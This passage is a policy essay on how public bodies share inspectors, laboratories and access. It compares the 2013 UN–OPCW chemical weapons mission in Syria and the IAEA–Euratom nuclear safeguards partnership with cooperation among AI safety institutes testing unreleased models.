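The agreement leaves expenses to separate arrangements and lets either organisation withhold information if it judges that sharing it could breach its own confidentiality rules. The confidentiality clause makes an exception for information that the General Assembly or the Security Council requests, but not for the Secretary-General's investigations. The OPCW therefore has a firmer duty to provide people for those investigations than to share information.

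The two sides signed a supplementary arrangement on 14 and 20 September 2012 that settled some of the practical details. It was meant to have the OPCW's staff ready for a request from the Secretary-General, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013). The same report lists Syria among six countries that had never signed the Convention. That October, 36 inspectors and headquarters staff rehearsed an investigation in Serbia, in the first such field exercise with live chemical agents. The exercise was for the OPCW's own investigations, but investigations for the Secretary-General need much the same skills. According to OPCW (2025), the organisation's members also asked it in 2013 to report any problems in staying ready.

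None of the published AI agreements provides for a rehearsal. A developer and an institute could hold one with few resources by using an old model, and would probably discover which logins and permissions were missing before they needed them.

### The 2013 mission to Syria

On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate an alleged attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. He set up a mission the next day. According to its final report, included in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Ban chose the Swedish professor Åke Sellström to lead the mission. The OPCW supplied a team under Scott Cairns, and the World Health Organization supplied medical experts under Maurizio Barbeschi. The OPCW's inspectors thus worked for a UN mission but kept their own team leader. Sellström, Cairns and Barbeschi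 all signed the report.

The mission assembled in The Hague on 2 April, twelve days after Ban created it, then waited four and a half months to enter Syria. The UN wanted to investigate allegations against both sides in the civil war, and the Syrian government did not agree to terms for the visit until mid-August. An agreement between lender and borrower can't remove this kind of delay, because the party under investigation has not signed it or anything else that requires it to admit inspectors.

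On 21 August, three days after the inspectors reached Damascus, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburbs of Ghouta. Ban told the mission to go there first. The inspectors spent seven and a half hours in total in the affected areas, under a ceasefire of five hours a day. A sniper attacked their convoy, but they collected 30 environmental samples and blood from 34 survivors.

The United Nations (2013) report on Ghouta describes how the inspectors handled their samples. They followed the OPCW's written procedures and filmed themselves collecting and sealing the samples. Until the handover, each sample was either under a tamper-proof seal or in an inspector's physical possession. On 31 August the inspectors handed the samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, with Syrian representatives as witnesses. OPCW staff checked and broke the seals, divided the samples, resealed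 them and distributed them to outside laboratories approved by the OPCW. Every transfer had a receipt.

Two laboratories separately tested the 34 blood samples. One found signs of sarin in 31 and the other in 29. They disagreed on only two samples, so a mistake by one laboratory could not plausibly explain the overall result.

The mission was just as strict with evidence from governments. Russia presented a report that found sarin at Khan al-Asal, and France presented one that found it at Saraqeb, in the north-west. The mission could not verify who had held either set of samples between collection and testing, so it didn't rely on them. It had its own evidence on Saraqeb, because its members had watched an autopsy in Turkey and taken samples from the body. It had no positive samples for Khan al-Asal and based its conclusion there on interviews and medical records.

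An AI institute that receives test results from a developer is in a similar position. Even if the results are right, the institute can't treat them as its own unless it can establish which model produced them and who has handled the transcripts since.

### The question outside the mandate

The mission could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had. Inter Press Service's *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) pointed out that this left an equally important question unanswered. According to RFE/RL, the governments of Britain, France and the United States said the report left no doubt that President Assad's government was responsible. The inspectors had given them relevant evidence in an appendix, which recorded the rockets' dimensions and estimated the direction from which some of them had come.

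The mandate was probably narrow because Syria might have taken even longer to admit inspectors who could name it as the culprit. Two years later, the Security Council created a separate investigation, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. According to the United Nations, it could take up only incidents in which an OPCW fact-finding mission had found that the use of chemical weapons was at least likely. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. A body that only establishes facts provokes less opposition, but someone else then has to draw the conclusion that matters most to the public.

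AI institutes have made a similar choice. UK AISI reports what a model can do but does not decide whether its developer may release it.

### Nuclear inspectors in Europe

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. In the European Union, Euratom's inspectors were already checking the same plants. For years, either the two inspectorates worked in joint teams or Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's inspectors watched.

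The IAEA and Euratom wasted a lot of effort by duplicating each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union* reports that one fuel plant took up 650 days of IAEA inspectors' time in a year. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries for its laboratory, and Euratom probably took at least as many for its own. About half the total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

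On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Under its principle of "one job, one person", only one organisation sends an inspector if a task needs just one. The two organisations also agreed to share laboratories, train inspectors together and use the same instruments. A joint committee that predated the partnership supervises their cooperation.

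The danger was that the IAEA would rely on Euratom's word. Some IAEA members would have objected, because Euratom belongs to the governments whose plants the IAEA is meant to check. Blix told his board in June 1992 that anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions.

At ordinary power reactors, the two organisations put this into practice as follows:

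1. They agree in advance on one full check of the nuclear material each year and three shorter inspections, which a single inspector from either side can carry out.
2. Cameras record what happens between visits. Euratom's inspectors may install and remove them, but the cameras are in sealed units.
3. Devices on the units record where they have been, so that the IAEA can tell whether a camera was in the right place.
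4. Staff from both organisations review the recordings together in Luxembourg.
5. Each organisation reaches its own conclusion.

The IAEA therefore depends on Euratom for some of the labour but can check the equipment that Euratom's inspectors handled. The checks were still incomplete in 1995, when engineers were working on a device to reveal tampering with one of the camera systems. *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* describes the same combination of single inspectors and quality control, and adds that inspectors had often divided the work this way before 1992 without a formal rule.

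Under the partnership, the IAEA's inspection effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, and at one German fuel plant it fell from 450 to 65. The partnership accounts for only part of the reduction, because two large plants had closed in the meantime and another was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were also IAEA officials describing their own division's work. The British government, which supported the partnership, likewise emphasised its cost-effectiveness (Hansard (1993)). The drop in person-days also doesn't show that inspectors would still notice missing plutonium.

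Sharing can also let mistakes go unnoticed, because two organisations that rely on the same sample may both be misled by the same error. The UN mission in Syria addressed this risk by duplicating the laboratory work, where duplication mattered most. AI institutes could similarly share routine tests but repeat those that produce the most alarming results, using different questions and grading software.

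Plant operators could not veto these arrangements, because their governments had accepted both inspectorates by treaty. They also had reason to like the partnership, which meant fewer visits and fewer conflicting demands. Developers that complain about requests from several governments might accept joint testing for the same reason.

### AI institutes

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Their institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, including its infrastructure, to explore exchanges of staff, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which required no special permission from a developer. The text that Britain published does not commit either side to lend the other anything in particular. The two sides would share information as far as their laws and contracts allowed, so the memorandum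 did not override a developer's contract that forbade one institute to pass something on.

The two institutes soon went further than the memorandum had promised by testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in late 2024. They ran separate but complementary tests and published the results together. Each institute already had its own relationship with both developers, so neither had to use the other's access. The question of consent therefore didn't arise, and the case doesn't show that one institute could have given the other access.

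In September 2025 the two governments included cooperation between the institutes in a wider technology deal. The American side reportedly suspended the deal that December over trade disputes. The institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but both could download that model. Later that year the American side reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI.

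The international network of AI institutes has also worked mainly with models it can test without the developer's permission. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's openly published Llama 3.1 405B. American, British and Singaporean staff led the exercise to see how small differences in how institutes set up a test change the scores. A second exercise compared two open-weight models in ten languages. A third, in 2025, covered agents, with separate work on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Participants in the third were more interested in the reliability of their methods than in the models' scores.

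That work is useful and takes few resources. Two institutes that get different results from the same public model can find out why without worrying about leaks. But it gives them no practice in the hardest parts of testing an unreleased model, such as protecting the weights or agreeing with the developer on what each may tell the others. The network, now called NAAIMES, has since moved on to written guidance.

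In 2026 CAISI also signed an agreement with a domestic partner, the General Services Administration (GSA). The GSA buys goods and services for other federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where officials can try out commercial AI models. CAISI contributes its knowledge of testing to the government's purchasing. The GSA has a collection of models in one place, but only on the terms it agreed with the sellers. Those terms might let an agency check whether a model summarises documents well but forbid attacks on its safeguards. CAISI still depends on its own agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

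### The three cases compared

| | UN and OPCW | IAEA and Euratom | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To establish whether an attack took place, without naming the attacker | To check that nobody diverts nuclear material | To develop tests and study models' abilities |
| Command | The Secretary-General's head of mission | Each organisation directs its own inspectors | Each institute directs its own staff |
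| What they share | Inspectors, procedures and laboratories | Inspectors' work, cameras, laboratories and training | Mostly methods and results |
| Cost | Left to separate arrangements; the split in 2013 is unclear | Shared tasks reduce the cost to both | Each institute seems to pay for its own work |
| Secrecy | Each organisation can withhold information under its own rules | Treaty rules protect companies' secrets | Laws and contracts with developers limit sharing |
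| Conclusions | The mission's own, with OPCW and WHO team leaders signing | Separate | Published jointly in some cases |
| Consent of the party under examination | Syria had to admit the inspectors | Governments gave it in advance by treaty | Needed for unreleased models, but not for open-weight ones |

The two older cases show that a public body can use another's staff and laboratories without giving up its own judgement. Two cases can't establish how often such arrangements work. It is also unclear which clause made them work, because the cases are so different. The UN borrowed staff and laboratories for one emergency, while the IAEA and Euratom inspect the same plants year after year.

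Both also had settled science to draw on, which AI evaluators lack. Chemists agree on how to find sarin in blood, so a Finnish laboratory and a Dutch one can test the same sample and expect the same result. An AI institute that borrowed another institute's test would have to judge for itself whether the test was any good.

The records are also uneven. The UN published its inspectors' methods in great detail because it expected governments to attack the findings. The main account of the nuclear partnership comes from its managers. Outsiders see the cooperation between AI institutes mainly through the exercises and reports that the institutes chose to publish.

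### Passing access on

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, could not test Mythos in April 2026. UK AISI could have helped it in several ways, which would have affected Anthropic differently.

The simplest option would have been for UK AISI to send its results to the BSI. Anthropic might still have objected to sharing a detailed report. If Anthropic's terms with UK AISI covered only the British government, UK AISI would have had to ask Anthropic first.

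UK AISI would have helped the BSI more by running the BSI's own tests. The BSI would write the questions, and UK AISI would put them to the model and send back the answers, so nobody in Germany would need access to the model. But the BSI would have to show its questions to UK AISI, and possibly to Anthropic too if the model ran on Anthropic's servers. It would also rely on UK AISI to run the tests properly. The IAEA accepts something like this when a Euratom inspector does a job for both organisations, but the IAEA has seals and recordings to check afterwards. The BSI would want full transcripts and a record of the model version and settings.

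UK AISI could also have given the BSI a login. That would have meant sharing the infrastructure itself, and it would have been the riskiest option for Anthropic because testers it hadn't chosen or vetted would have had access to its systems. A developer could reasonably insist on approving them. It is much harder to justify forbidding an institute even to tell an ally that it has found something dangerous.

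It is best to settle this in advance. The OPCW keeps a list of approved laboratories, so the UN did not have to look for any in September 2013. A developer and an institute could agree on a similar list of other public bodies that may receive results, submit tests or log in, each on stated security conditions. The developer could remove a body that leaked. A government might still forbid the sharing, but an institute with an alarming result could get a second opinion from a listed body without asking permission from the developer, whose release the result might delay.
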